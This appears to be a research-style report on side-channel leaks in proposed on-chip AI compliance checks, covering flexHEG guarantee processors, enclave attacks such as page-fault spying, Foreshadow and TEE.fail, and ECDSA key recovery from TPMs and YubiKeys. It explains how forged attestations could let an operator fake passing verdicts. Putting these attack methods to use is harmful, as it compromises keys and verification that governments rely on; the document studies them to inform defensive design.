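# Timing, power and cache side channels in on-chip AI compliance checks

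## How an on-chip compliance check works and who could watch it

An on-chip compliance check is a program that would run on or beside an AI chip and check whether the chip's work obeys an agreed rule. It would output a verdict, which is a signed pass or fail. Governments might want such checks if they agreed to limit some kinds of AI development but did not trust each other to comply. The operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that relies on the verdict. In a treaty, each would be a state or a company that answers to one.

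On-chip compliance checks are common in writing about AI treaties but mostly absent from real hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found on-chip verification in four. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the main designs as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

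Privacy is the main reason to run compliance checks on a chip. A neutral human inspector who reported only high-level findings could also do the job, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find one whom every major power would trust. They propose using hardware instead, which works only if the hardware keeps the information it checks private. A computer can leak information through how it runs as well as through its output.

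### One check from start to finish

Take a rule that no training run may use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers it learns; inference is the use of the finished model.)

The check must run somewhere the operator cannot tamper with. One candidate is a secure element, a small, separate, tamper-resistant processor that holds secret keys and runs a few trusted programs. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing one in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, a design they call flexHEG. The other candidate is an enclave, a protected region of a general-purpose processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read directly. Intel and AMD sell processors with enclaves, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a comparable mode.

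Before relying on any verdict, the verifier needs evidence that the chip is running the agreed program. The chip provides this through attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The statement contains a short fingerprint of the software, signed with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer fused into the silicon. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds that the statement should include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot replay an old statement. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for enclaves and similar technologies.) Attestation shows which code ran, but not that the code releases only what it should, and *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against confusing the two.

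*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step. When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The check would test whether this declaration is true.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists five sources of evidence for a compliance check: the contents of the chip's memory, the programs sent to the chip (called kernels), the traffic between chips, the chip's built-in counters of operations and memory use, and its power draw. Petrie and Aarne guess that a chip runs about ten kernels a second and that a kilobyte describes each one, so a job on 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records every second. No single secure element could hold that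 for long, so the check has to summarise the records as it goes.

A summary is enough for counting operations across many chips. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the secure element beside each chip keeps a list of operation counts, one for every chip whose results could have influenced its own, and sends that list ahead of any data it passes on. The receiver copies new entries and, where it already has one, keeps the higher count. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its results to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the results back, a single running total would count A's operations twice and reach 5,000. The list holds 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

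The check must also confirm that the job is what the operator declared. In training, chips that share a model repeatedly pool their updates to the weights, so the data that the operator labelled as weights should appear in that traffic. An operator could hide a forbidden model inside harmless-looking output, so checking only what leaves the cluster would not be enough. If the AI chip cannot be trusted to calculate as instructed, the secure element can recompute a random sample of the calculations and compare the results.

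Finally, the check compares the total with the ceiling, then signs and releases the result. Baker and colleagues would limit the result to a few bits. They would also have the chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, so that an operator could not discard an unfavorable one unnoticed.

The operator may want to hide everything the check reads to reach its result. Memory holds the model's weights, which reveal its size and architecture. Kernels and traffic show how a company trains its models, which is a trade secret, and whether it is training at all, which may be a military secret. Petrie and colleagues worry that verification by openness would speed up the transfer of technology between rivals and worsen the race.

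A verdict reveals some information by design. A pass under a ban on training shows that the chip was not training. A pass under a ceiling of 10^26 operations shows that the run stayed below the ceiling, but it should not show whether the run used 1% or 99% of the allowance. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the exported claim to take the form "less than X total FLOP" (floating-point operations), without an exact value. Their own counting scheme makes this harder to achieve. Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching the detailed log to exported data so that later jobs can combine counts correctly, but anyone who could read that log would learn how many chips took part and how much work each did. The log would presumably have to stay encrypted between secure elements, with only the comparison going to the verifier.

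A false alarm can also put pressure on an operator to reveal the same secrets, since showing the job is one way to prove that it was compliant. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator could instead show a different compliant job that triggers the same error.

### What a side channel gives away

A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs, such as its time, power or memory use, rather than through its output. Some invented but realistic examples show how a compliance check could have one.

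Suppose a check fingerprints all the weights in a chip's memory and reads them over the chip's PCIe link, the standard connection inside a server, which carries about 128 gigabytes a second on an H100. Reading a 16-gigabyte model takes at least an eighth of a second, and reading a 64-gigabyte model takes at least half a second. Anyone who can time the check can therefore tell which model is larger, even though both pass.

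Suppose the check counts operations for every job but recomputes a sample of the arithmetic only when it detects training. Recomputing draws extra current, so a meter on the power supply would record a bump for training jobs but not for inference jobs.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor, and programs on the same processor often share one. If the check looks up each kernel in a table of known kernels, each lookup loads a row of the table into the cache and pushes other data out. Another program sharing the cache can fill it with its own data beforehand, time how long that data takes to read back afterwards, and work out from the slow reads roughly which row the check used.

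Nobody appears to have published measurements of what a real compliance check leaks through timing, power or cache side channels. The evidence comes from other systems, mainly enclaves and ordinary AI jobs, so conclusions about compliance checks have to be inferred from it.

A side channel can carry more information than the output it accompanies. A pass or fail verdict is one bit, but if an observer can distinguish 1,000 possible arrival times for it, the timing can carry up to log2(1,000), or about ten, additional bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to show that an operator faking hardware failures to signal to the outside could convey at most 13 bits by cutting off a response at one of 8,000 possible points. The paper's proposed gateway sends the verifier only fingerprints of a data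 centre's traffic. The operator controls a further stage that re-times these fingerprints, because the device that computes them could otherwise signal to the verifier through the gaps between messages. That signal would be deliberate (a covert channel), whereas a side channel is usually accidental, but the receiver measures the same thing in either case.

What leaks matters as much as how it leaks. A side channel can expose the data itself, such as weights, users' prompts or secret keys, or facts about the data, such as the model's size, the number of layers, the type of job or the hour it started. Enclaves mainly protect the data itself, though attacks such as Foreshadow have extracted that too. Enclaves encrypt what they write to main memory, but Gloria Z points out that whoever controls the machine can still see the access pattern, the sequence of memory locations that the program touches.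 *Privacy Foundations* describes the same gap in laboratories that connect AI models to their instruments. Even when every channel for data is sealed, the pattern of jobs reveals research strategy through timing, power and competition for the cache.

A channel much too slow for stealing a model can still reveal what type of job a cluster is running. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day out of a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take roughly 20 million years, but revealing whether the cluster is training anything takes only one bit. Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every last bit is probably futile.

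### Who could watch, and from where

The verifier is the only observer certain to see something, because it receives the verdicts and can note when each arrives, how often they come and when one is late. Some schemes would give it much more information. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip, recorded 23.4 hours of work, and fitted a model to the permitted work alone. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In that set-up the verifier receives the raw trace, which contains far more information than a pass or fail. Baker and colleagues recognise that such devices could conceal espionage functions. They propose having both sides vet the designs, letting the operator limit how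 much the devices send out and what they send, and having the operator's staff accompany inspectors. How much the verifier can measure therefore depends partly on negotiation.

Another tenant, a customer who rents part of the same machine, can observe much less because it cannot attach a probe or read the machine's logs. It can still run its own programs and time them to detect when someone else is using the shared caches, memory or links between chips. *Privacy Foundations* cites demonstrations of this between tenants on the kind of multi-GPU machine used for scientific AI. A very large training run probably fills its machines and shares them with few other tenants, so this observer matters more for smaller jobs.

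A foreign hosting company owns the building and the machines. It controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, so it can watch an enclave's access pattern and interrupt its work. It also has plenty of information without mounting an attack. Ansari lists chip-hours, types of chip, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the records that cloud companies already collect for business reasons, and billing records show much of a job's size. The host can also clamp a meter to any cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this on an H200 for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), and, by Kimpson's account, their classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen model families. With physical access, the host could also tap the wiring between processor and memory to extract keys,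 which Gloria Z considers fairly easy for a state. FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is meant to prevent such physical attacks.

An intelligence service might watch from orbit or from a neighbouring rack. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, but this doesn't show that they can detect a check lasting a fraction of a second on one chip. Radio emissions, power lines and heat can also carry signals out of a building, and Cankaya and colleagues leave these outside the scope of their design. A greater worry is that the service could gain someone else's access by bribing a technician, breaking into the host's records or copying the output of the verifier's probe. Under a treaty, the observers may not be independent of each other, because the host may answer to the verifier's government. Gloria Z expects parties in that setting to collude more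 readily than in ordinary cloud computing.

The operator already knows its own job, so the secret it might want is the check's rule. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could run its tests inside an enclave without fully disclosing them. Petrie and Aarne's discussion of checks that classify jobs by their general pattern shows why this secrecy would help. An operator that does not mind detection can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes, but one that must avoid detection would find this much harder without knowing what the check looks for. They doubt that anyone could keep such rules secret from a state, and some agreements would need open rules anyway. The operator is also best placed to learn the rule, because it owns the chips, chooses the jobs, and could submit thousands of slightly different ones and time the check on each. A leak that exposed jobs to outsiders could therefore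 also expose the rule to the operator.

One view is that a simple, separate processor beside the AI chip can read everything it needs and still keep the job private. A second, based on the long record of attacks on enclaves, is that such hardware hides data but not behaviour. A third is that the job itself reveals more through its current, heat and traffic than any check could add. The views differ on whether a check's behaviour depends on the job it examines, whether an outsider could measure that variation, and whether engineers can, with acceptable overhead, make checks constant-time, so that their timing and memory use do not vary with the secrets they handle.

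## The view that a separate, simple processor can keep the job private

FlexHEG is the most developed version of this view. Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee processor, whose only task is to check the AI chip, can be much smaller and simpler than that chip. It would contain no trade secrets, so its makers could publish the whole design and let rival states search it for back doors. It would also do the checking inside the device, so no sensitive data would have to leave. They describe the result as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

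Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that existing commercial security chips probably wouldn't be good enough. Companies rush them to market and plan for weaker attackers than states, and buyers can rarely judge how secure they are. Aarne and Petrie would rather build on open security-processor designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. If two blocs of states still distrusted each other, each could make its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. This would catch a processor rigged to give false verdicts but not a timing leak, because two unrigged processors running the same program would both slow down on the same jobs.

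The operator would also control when a verdict is released, because the guarantee processor would give its signed certificate to the chip's owner, who could then choose whether to show it to anyone. An earlier version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), likewise ruled out any reporting without the owner's permission and review. The operator would therefore have a simple defence against a verifier who wants to time the checks, since it could hold the certificates and send them all at the same hour each day. This defence fails if each certificate records when its check finished, or if the agreement requires immediate verdicts. It also offers no protection against a hosting company that monitors the power supply.

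### The interlock and the chip's memory

A guarantee processor needs data that the operator cannot fake. To provide it, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass on their way into the AI chip. The guarantee processor could then work without trusting the AI chip's internals or needing much help from its designer. It could also follow data between chips, which matters because any one chip in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

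An interlock could sit on the AI chip, beside it, inside its memory or in the network. The closer it is to the chip, the more data it must handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the wider cluster. Cloud companies already install their own versions, so an outside group could plausibly build one without redesigning the AI chip.

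The guarantee processor could also use direct memory access, which lets one device read another's memory without involving the other device's processor. It could then read everything in the AI chip's memory, including the weights and training data, so the job's privacy would depend entirely on what leaves the guarantee processor. Nvidia already allows third-party devices this access, although its confidential computing mode blocked it when Petrie and Aarne were writing in April 2025. A skilled operator might also falsify the data on its way to the guarantee processor, since it passes through several other components.

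The guarantee processor would encrypt data before sending it to other chips, so that someone tapping the cables could not read it. Chips need each other's public keys for this, and Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to get them. Each processor could look the keys up in a table stored on the device, or ask an outside authority for permission to contact a list of other chips. Asking an authority would reveal the cluster's size and layout before the job started. Petrie and Aarne suggest that this openness could be useful for international coordination, but it would give up some of the privacy that the rest of the design is meant to protect.

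The sealed enclosure could contain a fine conductive mesh. Cutting or drilling the mesh would change its electrical properties, causing the device to erase its keys. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering might be enough for treaty verification. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

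Even an unbroken enclosure needs a cable to bring power in and air or coolant to carry out the heat, which can reach 1,200 watts per AI chip. The enclosure can stop someone from touching a probe to the memory wiring, but it cannot by itself hide how much current the whole device draws.

### Four ways of checking

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways for the guarantee processor to decide whether a job complies, some much more private than others.

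The simplest method is to keep logs for a human auditor. The device copies the chip's memory at random moments and stores a fingerprint of each copy. During an audit, the operator supplies the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The fingerprints prevent the operator from substituting different copies. The auditor sees nearly everything, so side channels hardly matter. Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing this loss of privacy by delaying the auditor's access, or by opening the logs only after an incident, as investigators do with an aircraft's black box.

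Automated scanning would leave the operator's software alone and classify the job from what the guarantee processor can measure, such as clock cycles, power use, the number of chips and the pattern of traffic between them. A language model running inside the device could also review the logs. Petrie and Aarne argue that running the model locally would give the operator good evidence that it was not sending anything else out. Scanning relies on general patterns, so it will sometimes misclassify a job.

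For ambitious research, they favor the declared compute graph, a record of each operation in the job and the data it used. The operator's software would declare the operations, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random sample. For a job with a fixed structure, the operator could declare the whole graph in advance. In some models, however, the input data determines which parts run, so the software would have to declare each operation as it happened. The guarantee processor would then periodically test the growing record against the rule.

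The remaining option is a restricted framework, which would let programmers reach the chip only through a limited set of commands. The framework could leave out forbidden operations, or require developers to declare the model's size and number of layers at the start. Developers would have to adapt their work to it, which is a serious drawback. But it may be the easiest method to keep private, because a check could read the same few declared numbers for every job. Scanning and compute graphs both take more work for larger jobs, unless the designers deliberately prevent it.

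Whichever method they use, the devices would have to summarize the details before sending anything out. Petrie and colleagues describe a chain of receipts, in which each device's receipt records its own operations, a second receipt gives only their sum, and a third shows only that the sum is below the limit. This works when a program can apply the rule. For vaguer rules, such as whether a model is "safe", they suggest that the verifier's representative could study the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember.

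### What the side-channel requirement covers

Petrie and Aarne list eight requirements for the guarantee processor. One is that it should perform cryptography without revealing information through side channels such as timing or power. They do not require the same of the compliance check, although it handles the weights and the training data. An engineer could therefore meet all eight requirements with a check that takes twice as long on a model twice the size, which would reveal the model's size to anyone who could time it.

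Petrie and Aarne do apply the idea elsewhere in the design. To save computing power, a guarantee processor could authenticate only a random selection of the data packets that chips send each other. They point out that the processor's cryptographic hardware would probably have to run all the time, because an attacker who noticed it switching on could tell which packets it was protecting. A private compliance check would likewise need to keep working at a steady rate, whether or not it had anything to do. Packet authentication, though, is meant to stop someone from altering packets undetected, not to hide the job.

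Two of their broader design goals come close to filling the gap. One is protection against non-invasive attacks, a category that normally includes timing and power measurements, but they justify it as a way to stop operators evading the rules. The other is to have no back doors for surveillance, which concerns deliberate leaks. They also want to protect model weights and architecture details from thieves. Their examples of attacks include firmware bugs, physical tampering and stolen authorisation keys, but not measuring how long a check takes.

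It makes sense to worry about keys first, because an operator who stole a signing key could forge verdicts, and the verifier would have no reason to trust any of them. A leak of the job type would harm the operator's privacy but leave the verdicts sound. Still, their research plan has the same gap. They estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and at least four to develop basic checks. They want red teams to act as attackers and test how robust the checks are, but set no goal for limiting what the checks reveal to someone watching.

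### What physical separation removes

Research on enclaves offers a broader argument for separate hardware. A modern processor has several cores, each able to run its own program, and a core stays fast partly by storing information about its recent activity. Another program on the same core can detect traces of that activity, much as it could with a shared cache. Van der Maas (2023), in *Protecting enclaves from side-channel attacks through physical isolation*, concludes that enclaves and untrusted software should not share cores, because erasing the traces every time a core switched between them would slow ordinary programs too much.

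Praesidio, the system that van der Maas built to test this idea, runs enclaves on small secure cores and everything else on fast ones. An attacker on a fast core has no access to the secure core's branch predictor (which guesses what a program will do next), its arithmetic units or its record of recent memory addresses. This separation also blocks transient-execution attacks, which read data left behind by instructions that a core started and then discarded. The secure cores may take up little space. On Apple's A12 phone chip, which van der Maas uses for comparison, a small core occupies about 0.5% of the chip's area, roughly a fifth as much as a large core.

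Separate cores can still share the last-level cache and main memory, and Praesidio needs additional defences there. For example, memory chips return data faster from a row that some program has just opened, so an attacker can work out which row another program used. Designers can divide the cache between programs and give each program its own queue for memory requests. Van der Maas's threat model excludes power measurements and programs whose sequence of steps depends on a secret. The time between an enclave's responses can reveal such a secret even on a perfectly isolated core, so van der Maas makes the enclave's developer responsible for preventing this.

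For flexHEG, this is good evidence that a separate guarantee processor would defeat attacks that depend on sharing a core or its caches. An outside tenant could not fill a cache to learn which row of a table the check looked up, because the check would never use that cache. But if the guarantee processor reads the AI chip's memory, the two will compete for access to it. A program on the AI chip might detect the resulting slowdown in its own reads, which would reveal when the check was running and perhaps which part of memory it was reading. On a large training run, that program would normally belong to the operator, who already knows what the job is, so the leak would be more useful for cheating the check than for spying on the job.

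The degree of separation also depends on where the guarantee processor goes. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's chips reportedly already contain between 10 and 40 small management cores, which a firmware update could adapt to run the check. Putting the check on the AI chip would make its data harder to fake and its circuits harder to tamper with. But the check would then share a piece of silicon with the job and have access to the same memory, which would give up some of the isolation that makes a separate processor attractive.

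### Separate security chips that leaked

Physical separation has not stopped security chips from leaking their own keys. Trusted platform modules, or TPMs, are small security processors found in almost all modern computers, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that some could meet a minimal version of their requirements. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (*TPM-FAIL*, 2019) timed TPMs from four manufacturers as they produced digital signatures. Three were dedicated chips, and the fourth, Intel's, was a program running on a separate small processor called the Management Engine, which Petrie and Aarne mention as a relative of the guarantee processor.

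The attack used a weakness in how the TPMs handled a common signature scheme called ECDSA. Each signature needs a fresh secret random number, k. The signer derives a public number r from k and calculates s = (h + r × d) / k, where h is a fingerprint of the message, d is the private key and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Since h, r and s are known, anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for the private key.

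Intel's TPM took about 130 milliseconds to sign, but it skipped work when k, the secret random number generated for each signature, began with zeros. Every four leading zero bits saved roughly one millisecond. Moghimi and colleagues used the timing to pick out signatures whose k began with four zero bits, which gave them four bits of information per signature. They recovered the key from 78 such signatures using lattice reduction, a method for finding unusually small solutions to systems of equations. The 78 signatures provided 312 bits of information, slightly more than the 256 bits in the key. One k in 16 starts with four zero bits, so they needed about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in all.

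The STMicroelectronics TPM worked through k one bit at a time and skipped any leading zeros, so its timing revealed even finer detail. Moghimi and colleagues generated 40,000 signatures and recovered the key from the fastest 35. They also attacked Intel's TPM from another computer on a local network, by repeatedly starting to log in to a VPN server that used the TPM to prove its identity. Low speed made the leak easier to exploit, because on a slow processor a small difference in work causes a delay long enough to measure despite network noise. A simple guarantee processor could have the same problem.

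In 2024 the security company NinjaLab reported a different flaw, in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. Its attack, EUCLEAK, targets the division by k in the formula above. Infineon's software did this division with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose running time depends on its inputs. To protect k, the software first multiplied it by a random 32-bit number. Roche explains in *EUCLEAK* that the timing leaked enough to reconstruct this product. An attacker could then recover k, and from it the private key, by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of the 32-bit number.

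NinjaLab worked out how Infineon's software behaved by studying a more open smart-card platform with a similar chip. It then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to accounts. The attacker must record the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe held close to it, but needs only a few recordings. The table compares this with the TPM attacks.

| Device | Where the attacker measured | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
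|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TPM | Same computer, as administrator | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel TPM | Same computer, as ordinary user | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel TPM | Another computer, through the VPN | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics TPM | Same computer, as administrator | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Infineon chip in a YubiKey | Probe beside the chip | A few | A few minutes |

Certification missed both problems. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international security standard, against requirements that explicitly included resistance to timing attacks. The Infineon flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels.

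Expert testing can miss such leaks too. Moghimi and colleagues noticed in 2019 that Infineon's TPM did not sign in constant time, but could not find a way to exploit it. Five years later, NinjaLab found that the flaw it had discovered also affected Infineon's TPMs. The uneven timing may have had a different cause, but the episode is a reason not to dismiss a timing variation just because nobody has yet found a way to exploit it.

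### How far the fixes go

One can reply that both attacks exploited signing routines whose running time depended on secret numbers, and that the manufacturers fixed them. Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released an update in November 2019, nine months after Moghimi and colleagues reported it. STMicroelectronics supplied a new version of its chip, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it. Nuvoton's TPM already signed with ECDSA in constant time, so the flaw was avoidable.

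NinjaLab began disclosing the flaw on 19 April 2024, and by 26 July, about three months later, Infineon had confirmed that it had a tested patch, according to SC Media. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's library with its own, according to Biometric Update's *Side channel vulnerability found in legacy YubiKey firmware*. The security firm NCC Group later set out to reproduce the attack. Its researcher Kondziela (2025) writes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are no longer vulnerable.

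These cases also give some support to the argument for open designs. Because the affected code was proprietary, Moghimi and colleagues had to treat the TPMs as black boxes, and NinjaLab needed a substitute device to understand Infineon's software. With a published guarantee processor, researchers could read the signing routine and might find a flaw in less than 14 years. Openness doesn't guarantee security, though, and Moghimi and colleagues recall that OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library, was also once vulnerable to remote timing attacks.

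The reply is convincing for signing keys, but it leaves open whether the compliance check would leak. Signing involves the same amount of data every time, so making every signature take as long as the slowest adds little delay. In Intel's case, the fastest and slowest signatures differed by only a few milliseconds. The slowest compliance check could take many times longer than the fastest, because one job may use far more memory and many more operations than another.

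A simpler option is to delay the answer. Moghimi and colleagues suggest that an operating system could hold back each TPM response until a fixed time has passed, but they warn that this needs a reliable upper limit on how long the work can take. For a compliance check, that limit would have to cover the largest job the chip could run. Waiting would hide the check's duration from a verifier who sees only the verdict, but not from someone measuring power, unless the guarantee processor kept doing similar work until the time was up.

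## The view that enclaves hide data but not behaviour

Nobody has yet built a guarantee processor, but enclaves are already on sale, so compliance checks under an early agreement might have to run in them. Sceptics object that an enclave stops its host from reading its memory but does little to stop the host from watching how it behaves. Ansari calls the history of SGX, Intel's original enclave technology, cautionary because researchers have repeatedly broken it through side channels and induced faults. Gloria Z considers today's enclaves too vulnerable to use in a treaty.

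Neither Gloria Z nor Ansari thinks the problem is hopeless. Gloria Z describes the security issues as "numerous and fixable", and Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that shows evidence of an attack afterwards, not hardware that nobody can break. The sceptical case therefore depends on how much of the attack record still applies when the owner of the machine also owns the job running on it.

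### Watching an enclave through page faults

Processors divide memory into pages of 4,096 bytes. The operating system keeps a page table, which records where each page is and whether a program may use it. If a program touches a page marked unavailable, the processor pauses the program and calls the operating system. Operating systems rely on these events, called page faults, to manage memory. SGX lets the operating system control the page table, even though it treats the operating system as a possible attacker.

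Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015), in *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, used page faults to spy on protected programs. The attacker first runs an unprotected copy of the target program and records which pages it accesses, to find short sequences, usually two or three pages long, that occur only when the program calls a particular function.

In the attack itself, the operating system marks the relevant pages as unavailable and lets the enclave run. When the enclave tries to access one of them, the processor transfers control to the operating system. Before the transfer, SGX clears the registers and hides the last 12 bits of the address, so the operating system can identify the page but not the byte. The operating system logs the page, makes it available, withdraws the previous one and resumes the enclave. The program still produces the right answer. Afterwards, the attacker compares the log with the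 sequences from the practice runs.

Suppose a program calls one function to greet men and another to greet women, and the functions are on different pages. A fault on either page reveals the user's sex to the operating system, even though the system never sees the user's data.

Most cache attacks are noisy, so the attacker has to average over many runs. This largely limits them to secrets a program uses repeatedly, such as cryptographic keys. Page faults have no noise, and Xu and colleagues needed only one run to extract large amounts of data from each of three widely used programs.

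The first, FreeType, draws text on a screen. Each letter takes a different path through the code and causes a different number of faults. Xu and colleagues had it draw all 39,719 words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and recovered the text perfectly in all ten attempts.

The second, Hunspell, checks spelling by looking up each word in a table it builds from a public dictionary. Looking up a word accesses the same memory pages as storing it did, so the pages usually identify the word. Where several words shared the same pages, Xu and colleagues used a language model to pick the most likely one. They recovered 89% of the book's words exactly.

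The third, libjpeg, decodes images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and takes a shortcut when a row or column of a block is uniform. Xu and colleagues used the number of faults, which shows how much detail each block contains, to redraw the outlines of most pictures. They also worked out each image's dimensions by counting how often the program started a new row of blocks.

A compliance check could leak in similar ways. Looking up kernels in a table of known kernels is much like looking up words in a dictionary. If the check runs extra code only for training jobs, a page fault on that code reveals the job type. If it goes through a model layer by layer, counting the faults at the start of each layer gives the number of layers, just as counting rows gave the height of a picture.

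The attack slows the program down. Drawing the book took 19 seconds instead of 5, and decoding one large image took 17 seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second. Xu and colleagues thought the delay on smaller inputs could pass for normal variation in speed on a busy cloud. They ran the attack before SGX processors were available, on a prototype of Haven, a Microsoft system for running ordinary Windows programs inside enclaves, so their timings may not match real SGX hardware.

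### Caches and single-stepping

Page faults show activity only in blocks of 4,096 bytes. According to *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside SGX Enclaves* (2016), Intel has said that its architecture is meant to protect against side channels at the level of a cache line, which is 64 bytes. The paper suggests that Intel may therefore have considered page-level leaks too coarse to be its main concern. Preventing page faults doesn't close this channel, because the processor also marks page-table entries when it uses them, and the operating system can read the marks.

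An enclave's data sits unencrypted in the processor's caches, where other programs cannot read it but can use timing to detect which cache lines the enclave has used. A hostile operating system can do this much better than another tenant could, because it can choose which programs share the enclave's core, stop the rest from running and interrupt the enclave at useful moments. *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* (Hahnel, Cui and Peinado, 2017) makes the same argument about the operating system's advantages and presents two more side channels it could use.

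The operating system can also run an enclave one instruction at a time. SGX-Step, an open-source tool, sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after each instruction, so the attacker can inspect the cache or the page table between steps. Even the number of instructions could be revealing. If a check runs a loop once for every megabyte of a model's weights, the count gives the model's size almost exactly, whereas timing the check would give a less precise estimate because other activity on the machine affects how long it takes.

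### Foreshadow and stolen keys

Page faults, cache timing and single-stepping reveal what an enclave does. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to read the data inside it, using a transient-execution attack. Processors save time by starting instructions before checking that the program may run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but what those instructions loaded stays in the cache.

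*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains how to steal one byte from an enclave in three phases. The attacker first gets the byte into the L1 cache, the small cache closest to the core. A hostile operating system can do this without running the enclave, because the SGX instruction that brings enclave pages back into protected memory leaves a decrypted copy of the whole page in the L1 cache.

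Next, the attacker's program tries to read the byte. SGX would normally return a dummy value, but the attacker has already marked the page as unavailable in the page table, and the processor handles that fault before it reaches the SGX check. Meanwhile, it still fetches the real byte from the cache and passes it to the next few instructions, which use it to choose one of 256 slots in the attacker's array and load that slot into the cache.

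Finally, the processor discards the forbidden instructions, and the attacker times a read of each slot. Only the slot already in the cache loads quickly. If that is slot 83, the secret byte is 83. Repeating these steps can reveal the enclave's entire memory.

Page-fault attacks work only if the enclave's access pattern depends on its secrets, but Foreshadow works even on flawless code, so careful programming could not have prevented it. The basic version does not require control of the operating system, so another cloud tenant on the same machine could use it.

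The attack also exposed the keys that make attestation trustworthy. An enclave uses a sealing key to encrypt anything it stores outside protected memory. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted this key from an enclave that Intel had written and used it to decrypt the stored data of Intel's quoting enclave, which signs attestations. That data contained the machine's private attestation key, which they used to convince a remote party that a genuine enclave was running, when the code was running outside SGX under their control.

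An operator with such a key could write a program that always reports a pass, sign a statement that the agreed compliance check produced the result, and train whatever it liked. The verifier could not detect the forgery from the signature, which would be valid.

One stolen key threatened every SGX machine, because Intel had protected users' privacy by designing attestations so that nobody could tell which machine had signed them. The key could be used to sign attestations for any number of fake machines until Intel revoked it. A treaty could limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, which the verifier can match to a register of chips. An operator would then have to steal a key for every chip whose verdicts it wanted to forge. But the verifier would also learn which chip issued each verdict, and might be able to work out how many chips a job used.

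### TEE.fail and physical access

Foreshadow needs only software, but TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, requires someone to open the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

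The processor encrypts this traffic, but Intel's server chips encrypt it deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the data can still recognise it when it is written there again.

Chuang and colleagues used this to attack the enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The enclave signs with ECDSA, so learning k, the secret random number behind a signature, reveals the private key. To save time, the signing program fills a table with precomputed values and looks one up for every few bits of k. They recorded the encrypted form of each value as the program stored it, then matched each lookup to an entry. They needed one signature to recover the key, while the timing attack on Intel's TPM needed more than a thousand. They could then forge attestations for both SGX and Intel's newer technology,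 TDX. The machine they took the key from had all of Intel's security updates.

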